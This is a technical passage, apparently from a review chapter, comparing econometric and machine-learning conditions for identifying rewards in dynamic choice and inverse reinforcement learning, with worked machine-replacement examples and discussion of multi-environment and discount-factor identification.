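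The choice of potential is also harmless for comparing plans in the original environment. A potential adds Φ(s) to the value of every plan that starts in state s, so it cancels when we compare two plans. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare any two policies with log π as the reward. If the machine starts new, always keeping it earns −9 under the true rewards and always replacing it earns −20. Under the log-policy reward, the totals are −2.87 and −13.87. The difference is 11 in both cases. Magnac and Thesmar's comparison of two plans and Aguirregabiria's b_a are identified for the same reason. The cancellation fails once the transitions or the discount factor change, although the economists' criterion shows that some other predictions remain valid.

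Fixing the reference action's reward preserves the meaning of the reward function only if the potential is constant. This requires the assumed and true rewards of that action to differ by the same amount in every state.

In the good-or-worn machine example, the recovered rewards depend heavily on which action's reward is set to zero. Replacing the machine costs 1 in either condition, so setting that reward to zero gives the potential (10, 10), which adds 1 to every reward. Keeping the machine earns 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is worn. Setting those rewards to zero instead gives the potential (−7.73, −5), and replacing then appears to cost 1.77 for a good machine and to earn 0.95 for a worn one. Both normalizations fit the owner's choices perfectly, so we cannot tell from them which action's reward was safe to set to zero.

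## Restricting the reward: exclusion restrictions and state-only rewards

Choices cannot show which action's reward is safe to fix, so the identifying assumption has to come from knowledge about the reward itself. Economists often look for an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects the future but not the current reward. Machine learning researchers have often assumed that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Both assumptions require the reward to satisfy linear equations. Any rival reward has to satisfy the same equations, which limits the potentials Φ that can transform the true reward into a rival.

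### A cost that does not vary with mileage

Rust's bus model has the simplest exclusion restriction. Mileage affects the running cost and the future, but Rust left it out of the reward for replacing an engine. If the true reward and an alternative both exclude mileage in this way, their replacement rewards differ by the same amount in every state. The potential relating them is then constant, so the rewards are identified up to a constant.

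The restriction amounts to |S| − 1 equations, just enough to remove every potential except the constants, so none is left over to test it. The restriction also doesn't identify the discount factor. The owner of the good-or-worn machine pays the same for a replacement in either condition. An observer who knows this and assumes β = 0.9 correctly finds that the one-period reward for keeping exceeds that for replacing by 3 when the machine is good and by 1.5 when it is worn. An observer who assumes β = 0 finds differences of 2.25 and 0.01, and fits the choices equally well.

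One more fact about the reward would identify β. The estimated difference in reward between running a good machine and running a worn one is 2.25 − 0.83β. If the observer knew from the machine's output that this difference is 1.5, β would have to be 0.9.

### Two ways to exclude a variable

Magnac and Thesmar proposed a restriction for this purpose in their Proposition 4. It concerns the current value of an action, U_a(s), which is their name for the difference in value between the two plans described earlier (action a and then the reference action J, or J twice). For Gumbel shocks it satisfies

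log [π(a|s)/π(J|s)] = U_a(s) + β Σ_s′ [P_a(s′|s) − P_J(s′|s)] m(s′),

where m(s) = −log π(J|s) is the expected loss from committing to J. Suppose the researcher knows two states in which U_a is the same. Subtracting one equation from the other removes U_a, and β equals the difference in the log odds divided by the difference in the expected loss. The divisor must not be zero, which is the proposition's rank condition.

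The new-or-old machine violates the rank condition. The current value of keeping it is 1.1 at both ages, so the exclusion restriction holds. But the owner replaces new and old machines equally often, so m is 1.39 at both ages and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, accept the proposition but doubt that anyone can defend its assumption in practice. Written out, the current value is

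U_a = r_a − r_J + β(P_a − P_J)Q_J,

so it contains the future value of the reference action. A variable that changes what the decision maker expects will usually change this term too.

Applied researchers tend to exclude a variable from r, whereas Magnac and Thesmar's proposition excludes it from U_a. In a study of housing, for example, Bayer and colleagues cited Magnac and Thesmar but argued that last year's amenities help residents predict a neighbourhood's future without affecting how much they enjoy living there now, which is a restriction on r.

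Abbring and Daljord worked out what the second kind of restriction implies. They set the reference action's reward to zero and assume that r_k(s₁) = r_l(s₂) for two known combinations of action and state. With the reference reward fixed, Q_J depends only on β, the transitions and the choice probabilities. Substituting for it leaves an equation in β alone:

log [π(k|s₁)/π(J|s₁)] − log [π(l|s₂)/π(J|s₂)] = βw(I − βP_J)^(-1) m.

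The row vector w equals P_k(s₁) − P_J(s₁) − P_l(s₂) + P_J(s₂), where P_k(s₁) is the row of P_k for state s₁. Because β also appears inside the inverse, the equation can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord proved that, under an extended rank condition, the number of solutions is finite if values of β near 1 are excluded.

The two restrictions coincide if J is replacement at a constant cost. Replacing then has the same value in every state, so the last term of U_a vanishes and U_a = r_a − r_J. This is why the good-or-worn machine had a single β. Abbring and Daljord show that stopping problems and renewal problems like this one have a unique solution.

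They differ if keeping is the reference action. Consider a machine that ages from 1 to 4 and then stays at 4 until the owner replaces it. Keeping it earns nothing at any age. Replacing it costs the same at ages 1 and 2, but the cost may differ at ages 3 and 4, perhaps because a dealer makes a generous trade-in offer at age 3. The owner replaces 34 per cent of machines at age 1, 25 per cent at age 2, 80 per cent at age 3 and 50 per cent at age 4. The equation becomes

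0.435 = 1.322β − 0.916β²,

which has the solutions 0.51 and 0.93. An owner who ignored the future would replace machines equally often at ages 1 and 2. A moderately patient owner waits for the trade-in offer at age 2, when it is one period away, but less so at age 1. A very patient owner waits at both ages, which narrows the gap again. The same gap can therefore come from either degree of patience.

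A researcher who applied Proposition 4 to this machine would drop the squared term and get 0.33, which is neither solution. The replacement rewards at ages 1 and 2 are equal, but the current values are not.

Unlike a reference action, this restriction can also be tested against data. If the owner replaced 35 per cent instead of 34 per cent of machines at age 1, no discount factor would solve the equation. Abbring and Daljord suggest combining several restrictions where possible, because the true β must solve all the resulting equations.

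### A reward that does not depend on the action

Abbring and Daljord's restriction can also equate the rewards of two actions in the same state. Imposing it on all actions in every state gives r_a = r_J for all a, which is a state-only reward, as in Ng and Russell's basic case. A state-only reward is therefore an exclusion restriction in which the excluded variable is the action, which affects the next state but not the current reward. No action's reward has to be known in advance.

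Every reward that fits the choices has the form r_a = log π_a + (I − βP_a)V. Setting r_a equal to r_J gives

log π_a − log π_J = β(P_a − P_J)V for every action a.

Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward can explain the choices if and only if some V solves these equations. If V is a solution, then V + Φ is another exactly when

(P_a − P_J)Φ = 0 for every action a.

Constant potentials always satisfy this, because each row of a transition matrix sums to one. The reward is identified up to a constant if no other potential does, which is true exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the differences P_a − P_J has rank |S| − 1.

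Suppose a service contract lets the owner of the new-or-old machine replace it free of charge. A new machine earns 1 and an old one earns 0, whatever the owner does. Keeping leads to an old machine and replacing to a new one, so P_keep − P_replace has the row (−1, 1) in both states. Its rank is 1, as required. This owner replaces 71 per cent of machines at either age, so the log odds of keeping are −0.9. The equations then read

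−0.9 = 0.9 × [V(old) − V(new)],

and V(old) is 1 below V(new). Inserting these values into the reward formula gives a reward that is 1 lower for an old machine than for a new one, which is correct.

There are |S|(|A| − 1) equations but only |S| − 1 unknown differences in V, so at least one equation is left over to test whether the reward is state-only. The good-or-worn machine fails this test because the choices for good machines require V(worn) − V(good) to be 5.01, while those for worn machines require 0.01. No state-only reward fits, as expected when replacement costs money. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which in a sense gives the reward that depends least on the action.

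The discount factor remains unidentified because β and V enter the equations only as the product βV. If a state-only reward fits at one positive discount factor, a different state-only reward fits at any other positive value. Someone who observed the service-contract owner and assumed β = 0.45 would conclude that a new machine earns 2 more than an old one.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

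Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used state-only rewards to make learned rewards work in new environments. Their method trains two models in alternation. A learner tries to behave like the expert, and a discriminator, which is a classifier, estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not the learner. In the first version of the method the discriminator has the form

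D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)],

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a function to be learned. The learner receives log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). This is the reward f plus an entropy bonus.

Training ends when the learner behaves exactly like the expert. Even the best discriminator then cannot distinguish the two, so D = ½ and f = log π. The method has learned the log-policy reward, which is enough for imitation but not for predicting behaviour under new transitions.

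Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a state-only reward g and a potential h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s).

If transitions are deterministic and the true reward is state-only, the logarithm of the expert's policy, log π, is r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f for every possible step shows that g equals r and h equals V, each up to a constant, if the steps connect the states well enough. In effect, the discriminator solves Cao and colleagues' equations without being given the transition matrices. If transitions are random, f varies with the next state but log π does not, so the argument holds only approximately.

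Fu and colleagues also proved that if the true reward is state-only, a learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all transitions must be state-only too. A learned reward containing a potential that depends on the original transitions would produce the wrong behaviour in some new environment.

They first tested the method on random problems with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state earned a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, but the version whose reward could depend on the action did not. After a change in the transitions, the action-dependent version did little better than acting at random. In a second test, an agent learned to reach a target in a maze and then faced a maze with the opening on the other side. Only the state-only version reached the target consistently.

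The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forward. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its front legs, so it needed a new gait. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| What the disabled ant was given | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from Fu and colleagues' method | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
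| State-action reward from the earlier method | −44.8 |
| The policy of an imitator trained on the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With the learned reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, though it scored well under half of what it did with the true reward. The imitator, nearly optimal before the injury, could not move forward after it. The table also shows that a state-only reward is not sufficient in practice. The earlier method, which evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, had trouble even in the original environment, and restricting its reward to states barely helped.

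### Which states do choices connect?

Fu and colleagues' theorem requires the transitions to link all states. They call two states linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The theorem needs this condition because the equation (P_a − P_J)Φ = 0 forces Φ(x) = Φ(y) when one action leads to state x and another leads from the same state to y. If all states are linked, Φ must be constant.

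A robot on a ring of four cells shows how this can fail. In each period it moves one cell clockwise or anticlockwise, so from cells 1 and 3 it can reach only cells 2 and 4, and from those only cells 1 and 3. The equations make Φ equal in cells 1 and 3 and equal in cells 2 and 4, but they don't link the two pairs, so the stacked matrix has rank 2 instead of 3. If the true reward is 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, the following rival reward produces the same behaviour.

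| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival reward | 2 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |

The difference would matter if the robot later became able to stand still. Standing still in cell 3 earns nothing under the true reward but 1 per period under the rival. If the robot can already stand still while the observer watches, all four cells are linked and the ambiguity disappears.

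Links are not enough when transitions are random. Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues did not specify exactly which actions must lead to the linked states, and that Fu and colleagues' result is false on some readings. Suppose a machine can be good, fair or worn. Its condition next period depends only on whether the owner has it serviced, not on its current condition.

| | Good | Fair | Worn |
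|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| No service | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Every state can lead to all three states, so they are all linked. But servicing does not affect the chance of a fair machine, so we cannot infer from the owner's choices how much a fair machine is worth. The rank is 1 instead of 2. Raising the reward for a fair machine by 0.73 and lowering each of the other two rewards by 0.27 leaves behaviour unchanged.

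Cao and colleagues' corrected version covers problems where transitions are deterministic, and problems where each state offers as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. In both cases, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. In other problems, the researcher has to check the rank.

A related condition applies to the finite-horizon problems discussed earlier, in which the reward may depend on the action but not on the date. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied this case for deterministic transitions in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The excluded variable is time, which affects how many periods remain but not the current reward.

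They represent the problem as a graph with a node for each combination of state and action, and an arrow wherever one combination can follow another. The graph is coverable if there is some number of steps after which the agent could be at any node. They prove that if every node can eventually be reached from every other, the reward is identified up to a constant for some horizon if and only if the graph is coverable. If T steps are enough to cover the graph, a horizon of 2T is enough for identification.

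For such graphs, coverable means the same as aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. The robot on the ring fails this condition because all its loops have even length. Letting it stand still in a single cell would be enough, since that creates a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should use a maze that lets the mouse stay where it is.

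Aperiodicity does not guarantee that all states are linked. Suppose a robot can wait in a room or enter a one-way corridor that passes through cell B, then cell C, and returns to the room. The graph is aperiodic because the robot can wait. But C always follows B, so in a problem with no end date and a discount factor of 0.9, raising the reward in C by 1 and lowering it in B by 0.9 does not change the robot's behavior. A known end date separates the two cells, because a robot that enters the corridor late may reach B but not C.

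### Goals and costs

The case for state-only rewards is strongest in robotics. The person who sets the task often cares where the robot ends up, as in the maze, and not which motor commands got it there. But movement uses energy and wears out parts, and a reward that accounts for these effects would depend on the action.

Fu and colleagues' tests in an unchanged environment suggest that the restriction can reduce performance. The table compares the two versions of their method on three simulated bodies.

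| Task | State-only reward | State-action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 136 | 139 | 141 |
| Ant | 1,089 | 1,239 | 1,538 |
| Half-cheetah | 892 | 1,840 | 1,811 |

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state made almost no difference for the swimmer but halved the score of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. There may be no state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour in the half-cheetah task, but training difficulties could also explain the lower score.

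Economists often want to measure the costs of actions, such as entering a market or replacing an engine. Rawat and Rust judge that economic applications rarely satisfy the assumptions of Fu and colleagues' theorem, because rewards in those applications inherently depend on actions.

In the original new-or-old machine example, where replacing costs 2 more than keeping at either age, the state-only restriction is false but passes its test. The log odds of keeping are 1.1 in both states, so the state-only equations have a solution, V(old) − V(new) = 1.1/0.9 = 1.22. The estimated reward is also 1.22 higher for an old machine than for a new one, although the true reward is 1 lower. Because replacing always produces a new machine, the extra cost of 2 appears in the estimate one period late, as a penalty of 2/0.9 = 2.22 for having a new machine. Subtracting the 1 that is truly lost through ageing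 leaves the estimated difference of 1.22.

The mistake shows up under the better maintenance considered earlier, which keeps half of the new machines new. The state-only reward predicts that the owner will replace 30 per cent of new machines and 16 per cent of old ones, instead of the true 21 and 34 per cent, because it includes a purchase cost even for machines that stayed new through maintenance.

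Economists' narrower restrictions are easier to defend individually. A mechanic can say whether it costs more to replace an engine with high mileage. Later adversarial work uses the fact that a reader can leave a serialized novel without penalty to fix the reward of one action. A researcher without such knowledge about actions may still be able to exclude the environment from the reward by assuming that the same reward applies under two different sets of transitions.

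## 2021 to 2026: observing the same agent under different dynamics

Better maintenance may slow a machine's ageing, but it gives no obvious reason for an old machine to become cheaper to run. In such cases, an observer can assume that the reward stays the same when the transitions change, without fixing any action's reward in advance. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this assumption can be enough to identify the reward. Suppose an observer knows the choice probabilities of two agents who share a reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the two environments differ enough, either no reward explains both agents or the reward is identified up to a constant.

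### What a second environment rules out

In one environment, the rewards that fit the choices differ by elements of the shaping subspace U(P), the set of changes (I − βP_a)Φ that leave a softmax policy intact. (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, restated this as a shaping theorem.) A rival reward that also fits a second environment P̃ must differ from the true one by an element of U(P̃). The reward is therefore identified up to a constant if and only if U(P) and U(P̃) share only the constant shifts. Written out, the equations

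(I − βP_a)Φ = (I − β̃P̃_a)Φ̃ for every action a

must have no solutions except constant Φ and Φ̃. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing, but they did not check the condition in their own experiment.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned the identification condition into a rank test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix with 2|S| columns, formed by placing I − βP_a and I − β̃P̃_a side by side for each action and stacking these blocks. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the highest rank possible because constant potentials always solve the equations.

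The reference action J gives a smaller version of the same condition. If a rival changes the reward of J by x, the first environment requires it to change the reward of action a by A_a x, and the second requires Ã_a x. Both can hold only if (A_a − Ã_a)x = 0. The reward is identified up to a constant when only constant x satisfies this for every action. The observer can then find r_J by writing r_a = A_a r_J + b_a for both environments and subtracting:

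(A_a − Ã_a) r_J = b̃_a − b_a.

Only r_J is unknown.

### The machine with better maintenance

This example uses the new-or-old machine again, with the better maintenance under which half of the new machines the owner keeps stay new. Replacing is the reference action.

| | Original machine | Better maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| New machines replaced | 25% | 21% |
| Old machines replaced | 25% | 34% |
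| b_keep for a new machine | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| b_keep for an old machine | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Only the first row of A_keep changes, from (1.9, −0.9) to (1.45, −0.45). The equation for a new machine is therefore

0.45 × [r(new, replace) − r(old, replace)] = 1.55 − 1.10 = 0.45,

so replacing an old machine costs 1 more than replacing a new one. Inserting this into r_keep = A_keep r_replace + b_keep shows that keeping an old machine also earns 1 less than keeping a new one, and that keeping earns 2 more than replacing at either age. These are the true differences, and only the overall constant remains unknown.

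The vector b_keep is the gain from keeping the machine once and then always replacing it. With better maintenance, a new machine that the owner keeps has an even chance of still being new, instead of old, when the owner replaces it next period. This raises the plan's value by 0.9 × ½ times the difference in reward between replacing a new machine and replacing an old one. The owner's choices show that the rise is 0.45, so the difference must be 1.

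### Only unpredictable responses are informative

Under Kalouptsidi and colleagues' criterion, the response to new transitions is predictable only if Ã_a = A_a. The left side of the equation for r_J is then zero for any r_J, so the observer would learn nothing about the reward from seeing the response. Cao and colleagues' theorem instead requires the two matrices to give different results when applied to any change in r_J except the addition of a constant. The economists' result about counterfactuals and the machine learning result about identification therefore concern the same matrix, A_a − Ã_a.

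The same reasoning applies to policies that change the reward. An observer learns nothing new about owners' costs from their response to a subsidy of known size, because the response was predictable. But if the replacement cost is halved and the owner responds by replacing 42 per cent of new machines and 55 per cent of old ones, the observer can work out that the replacement rewards were −2 and −3, including the constant that changed transitions leave undetermined.

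Between the two extremes, a second environment reveals part of the reward. Suppose a machine can have ten ages, and better maintenance affects only new machines, which may stay new instead of moving to the second age. Replacement works as before, so the potentials Φ and Φ̃ must be equal. The change in maintenance forces Φ to have the same value at the first two ages but does not restrict its values at the other eight. A third environment in which new machines stay new 80 per cent of the time imposes the same restriction and so adds no information.

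But the observer can predict what the owner will do in that third environment. Two environments generalize to a third if every reward that fits the first two gives the right behaviour in the third. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens if and only if observing the third would not narrow the set of rewards further. In the notation used here, every change that belongs to both U(P) and U(P̃) must also belong to the third environment's shaping subspace. They state this condition as an equality between the ranks of two matrices.

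### Two discount factors

The agents may also face the same transitions and differ only in patience. The condition then becomes

Φ − Φ̃ = P_a(βΦ − β̃Φ̃) for every action a.

Subtracting the equation for J gives (P_a − P_J)(βΦ − β̃Φ̃) = 0. If the stacked differences P_a − P_J have rank |S| − 1, then βΦ − β̃Φ̃ is constant. Φ − Φ̃ is then constant too, and so is each potential. Rolland and colleagues proved that this rank condition is also necessary, and noted that the same condition is needed to identify a state-only reward from a single agent. The robot that can only circle a ring of four cells does not meet the condition, so adding a second robot with a different discount factor would not identify the reward.

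The new-or-old machine passes. A second owner with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 replaces 18 per cent of machines at either age, compared with the first owner's 25 per cent. Their log odds of keeping are 1.5 and 1.1. Each owner treats both ages alike and the next state depends only on the action, so the value of a machine must change with age by the same amount D as its reward. If G is the one-period advantage of keeping,

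1.1 = G + 0.9D and 1.5 = G + 0.5D.

The solution is G = 2 and D = −1, as it should be.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They fitted a reward to one agent's policy from six random starting points. Each fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward. When they fitted a single reward to the agent's policies under discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error. They also studied a continuous problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, and concluded that two discount factors always suffice. That conclusion needs a qualification, because a reward that is linear in the state cannot be recovered from actions that do not affect the average next state.

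### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition in 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions. The rank was the required 35 in every problem. They then used a grid of 100 cells in which the agent's move sometimes fails and sends it to a random neighbouring cell. Observing the agent at failure rates of 20 and 40 per cent identified the reward up to a constant, as did observing it under two discount factors with a single failure rate.

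The condition is harder to meet than random transitions make it look. Many economic models contain an exogenous variable, one the agent cannot affect, such as the weather or the state of the market. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of agents or environments can identify the reward up to a constant in these models. Adding any function g(w) of the exogenous variable w to the reward of every action changes no choice in any environment, because the agent cannot affect w. The ambiguity is harmless for predicting behaviour, but it matters for welfare, because an observer cannot tell how much better off the agent is in a boom than in a slump.

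In one test, Rolland and colleagues added wind to the grid, which pushed the agent one cell further each period in one of four directions. Observing agents under different wind distributions never identified the reward. But observing four agents was enough to predict behaviour under any other wind distribution, and further agents added nothing. The researchers conjecture that the number of agents needed depends on how many values the exogenous variable, here the wind direction, can take.

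The other test used a standard model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. Two environments with productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 gave a rank of only 552. Functions of productivity alone account for 19 of the 247 missing dimensions. The rest are missing because the environments differ only in how productivity moves, while investment affects capital the same way in both. The firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6 could still be predicted.

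Rolland and colleagues could identify the reward in this model by assuming that it is a weighted sum of three known features: output, capital after depreciation and investment. This assumption identified the three weights exactly and left no additive constant undetermined, because no combination of these features is constant. Assuming a functional form is economists' usual remedy, applied here to two environments at once.

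### The environment as an excluded variable

An economist can derive the two-environment theorem without a second agent. Let the state be a pair (s, e), where s is the age of the machine and e is the maintenance regime, and suppose the regime never changes. The combined problem has 2|S| states, and a single potential on it consists of one function Φ for the first regime and another, Φ̃, for the second. If the reward may depend on e, both functions are free. Excluding e from the reward gives

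r(s, 1, a) = r(s, 2, a) for every s and a.

Any other reward function that explains the agent's behavior in both environments must satisfy the same equations, so the two changes to the reward, (I − βP_a)Φ and (I − βP̃_a)Φ̃, must be equal. This is again Cao and colleagues' condition. The environment is therefore an excluded variable in the economists' sense.

Earlier work in econometrics already contained the components of the two-environment theorem. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' remark that any |S| linearly independent restrictions identify the rewards covers this case. The combined problem needs 2|S| such restrictions, and a common reward supplies at most 2|S| − 1, which leaves the constant undetermined. Each equation above also has the form of Abbring and Daljord's restriction, but they fixed the reference action's reward and solved for the discount factor, whereas the theorem fixes the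 discount factor and does not need the reference reward. Magnac and Thesmar's exclusion restriction does not apply here, because the current value of an action generally changes with the transitions.

The theorem does not require an experiment, though Rawat and Rust describe it as useful to researchers who can run them. The variation in dynamics could also come from a reform that changes how fast machines wear out, or from two regions with different climates, if the rewards were the same. In a model of competing firms, a rival's position could serve a similar purpose if it affects what the rival will do next but not the firm's profit today. Because that position changes over time, the transition matrices would have to include its movements.

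### Testing whether the reward is the same

Two environments give |S|(|A| − 1) equations for r_J, of which |S| − 1 are needed to identify it up to a constant. That leaves |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 surplus equations, or 31 in Cao and colleagues' experiment with ten states and five actions. If no reward satisfies all the equations, the agents do not share a reward, or some other assumption of the model is wrong. Economists would call this check a test of overidentifying restrictions.

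The new-or-old machine example has one surplus equation. Better maintenance does not affect an old machine, so b_keep for an old machine must be the same in both environments if the reward is unchanged. It is 1.10 in both, although the owner now replaces 34 per cent of old machines instead of 25 per cent. If replacing had also become 0.1 cheaper, b_keep for an old machine would have fallen to 1.00, showing that the reward had changed.

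The test misses other changes. Suppose the better maintenance comes with a fee of 0.2 each time the owner keeps a new machine. The fee lowers b_keep for a new machine from 1.55 to 1.35 and leaves the value for an old one at 1.10, so the test still passes. An observer who doesn't know about the fee estimates that an old machine costs 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 more to run than a new one, when the true figure is 1. With a fee of 0.45, the estimated difference would be zero.

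An observer who does not know the discount factor β can use the surplus equation to identify it. For an old machine, b_keep is 1.10 in the original environment at any β and 0.661 + 0.488β under better maintenance, so the two are equal only at β = 0.9. The observer cannot then also use the equation to test the common reward, because this machine does not provide enough equations for both.

Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that no common reward exists, whereas Rolland and colleagues' proof assumes that one does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a test of whether a common reward exists. It gives a rank condition for the equations to have no solution, but uses it to search for unknown discount factors and assumes the common reward exists. The calculation also starts from exact policies. With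 estimated choice probabilities, the equations would almost never hold exactly, and a researcher would need to know how large a discrepancy chance alone could produce.

### Experts with unknown planning horizons

Yao and colleagues had in mind cases such as intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. The doctors may want the same outcomes but weight the near future differently. The observer doesn't know their discount factors in advance and has to infer them along with the reward. In this paper, the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches.

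With K experts there are K|A||S| equations and (K + 1)|S| unknown rewards and values, so each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns. In three small test problems, Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, a common reward existed only at the true discount factors. With two experts in the simplest problem, every pair of discount factors produced a reward that fitted perfectly. About 40 per cent of these rewards led to large errors in new tasks.

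Rawat and Rust cite this paper as showing that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. The paper supports a narrower conclusion, because its search covered three examples and proved nothing about others. If rewards may depend on the action, the new-or-old machine is a counterexample. Three owners with discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have log odds of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 of keeping the machine. Discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give the same log odds if ageing costs 2 instead of 1 and the advantage of keeping is 2.9 instead of 2. More owners would not help, since their log odds would lie on the same straight line.

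Yao and colleagues also developed a method for experts who always take the best action. In the simplest problem, it estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These values were wrong but in the right order, so an observer could learn which expert is more patient, but not by how much.

### Letting the observer choose the environments

Five years before Cao and colleagues' theorem, Amin and Singh let the observer design several environments in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Other researchers had already combined data from more than one environment, but *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that they were given the environments and wanted to reproduce the behaviour they saw.

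Their agent has a state-only reward and always acts optimally, so each choice reveals only which option is at least as good. If the observer can create any transitions, the method has two stages:

- The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. The winners go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one best state remains. A similar tournament finds the worst.
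- In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a lottery that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer adjusts α until the agent is nearly indifferent, halving the remaining range each time.

The second stage is the standard gamble, which economists have used to measure utility since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the example of the machine that is good, fair or worn, the owner's servicing decisions did not reveal the value of a fair machine. The observer could determine that value by offering the owner of a fair machine a lottery between a permanently good one and a permanently worn one.

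The observer can run these comparisons for all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of one hundredth of the range of rewards, about 21 experiments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant and a positive multiple. Under softmax choice, two environments can also identify the scale of the reward, because the frequency of each action reveals the size of the differences in value between actions, in units of the taste shocks.

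Few observers can set the transitions however they like. For those who must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh proposed picking the one that would rule out the most rewards if the agent gave its least informative response. They proved that this method eliminates nearly as many rewards as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

They tested it on an agent in a ten-by-ten maze whose walls the observer can move. One cell earned 10, five earned 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5 even for the best of the many mazes and settings they tried. The observer might learn from a single maze only that the agent heads for the richest cell. Moving the walls so that this cell is far away and a less rewarding one is nearby can show how the agent weighs one against the other.

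### Different people and outdated beliefs

Two environments usually contain different people. Owners who pay for better maintenance may be those who lose most from running old machines, and their rewards would then differ from other owners' for reasons unrelated to maintenance. The surplus equations can detect some of these differences, but the hidden fee shows that they miss others. If the second group of owners gained 0.2 less from keeping new machines, the estimates would change just as they do with the fee.

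Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent whose environment changes over time, an approach they consider especially relevant to economics and finance. This removes the differences between people but requires the agent to notice the change. Suppose maintenance improves, but the owner still believes that every new machine is old after one period and continues to replace 25 per cent of machines at both ages. An observer who uses the true transitions finds that b_keep is still 1.10 for both ages. The surplus equation holds, and the other equation implies that replacing an old machine costs no more than replacing a new one. The observer concludes that ageing costs nothing, because the owner did not react to a change that should have mattered.

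The observer could solve this by waiting until the owner has learned the new transitions, provided the reward does not change in the meantime. But if the owner expects the better maintenance to be withdrawn, the observer would have to include the expected change in the transition matrix, because the theorem treats each environment as permanent.

Small differences between environments also make the estimates sensitive to error. If better maintenance kept only one new machine in 20 from ageing, the observer would divide by 0.045 instead of 0.45 to find the difference in replacement rewards, and the same error in b̃_keep − b_keep would have ten times the effect. For this reason, Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned.

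Estimated transitions can satisfy the rank condition even when the true ones do not. Two samples from the same environment almost always give slightly different matrices, and this difference alone may produce the required rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank condition with a threshold. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the second smallest singular value of the stacked matrix must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. Otherwise, the two environments may not differ enough to identify the reward.

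## 2018 to 2026: reward transfer and counterfactual identification compared

An engineer who learns a reward from one robot and uses it to train another wants to know whether the reward transfers. Fu and colleagues ran an early test, presented at a conference in 2018, using a simulated ant with disabled legs. An economist who estimates a reward before a reform and uses it to predict behaviour afterwards wants to know whether the counterfactual is identified. If the reform changes only the transitions or the discount factor, the two questions are the same.

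### One condition in two notations

Suppose an observer knows the choice probabilities in environment P and places no restrictions on the reward. The rewards that fit are the true reward plus any element of the shaping subspace U(P). In a new environment P̃, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by an element of U(P̃). All the rewards that fit the old behaviour therefore predict the same new behaviour if and only if U(P) lies inside U(P̃). Both subspaces have one dimension per state, so one can contain the other only if they are equal:

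U(P) = U(P̃).

The economists' condition is Ã_a = A_a for every action a, which Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit to Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and to Norets and Tang. The two conditions agree. Each element of U(P) can be labeled by the change x = (I − βP_J)Φ that it makes to the reward of the reference action J. Since I − βP_J is invertible, x can be any vector, and the reward of action a then changes by A_a x. Two environments therefore allow the same combinations of reward changes exactly when their A matrices are equal.

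When several environments are observed, the intersection of their shaping subspaces replaces U(P) and must lie inside U(P̃). Rolland and colleagues' rank test checks this condition.

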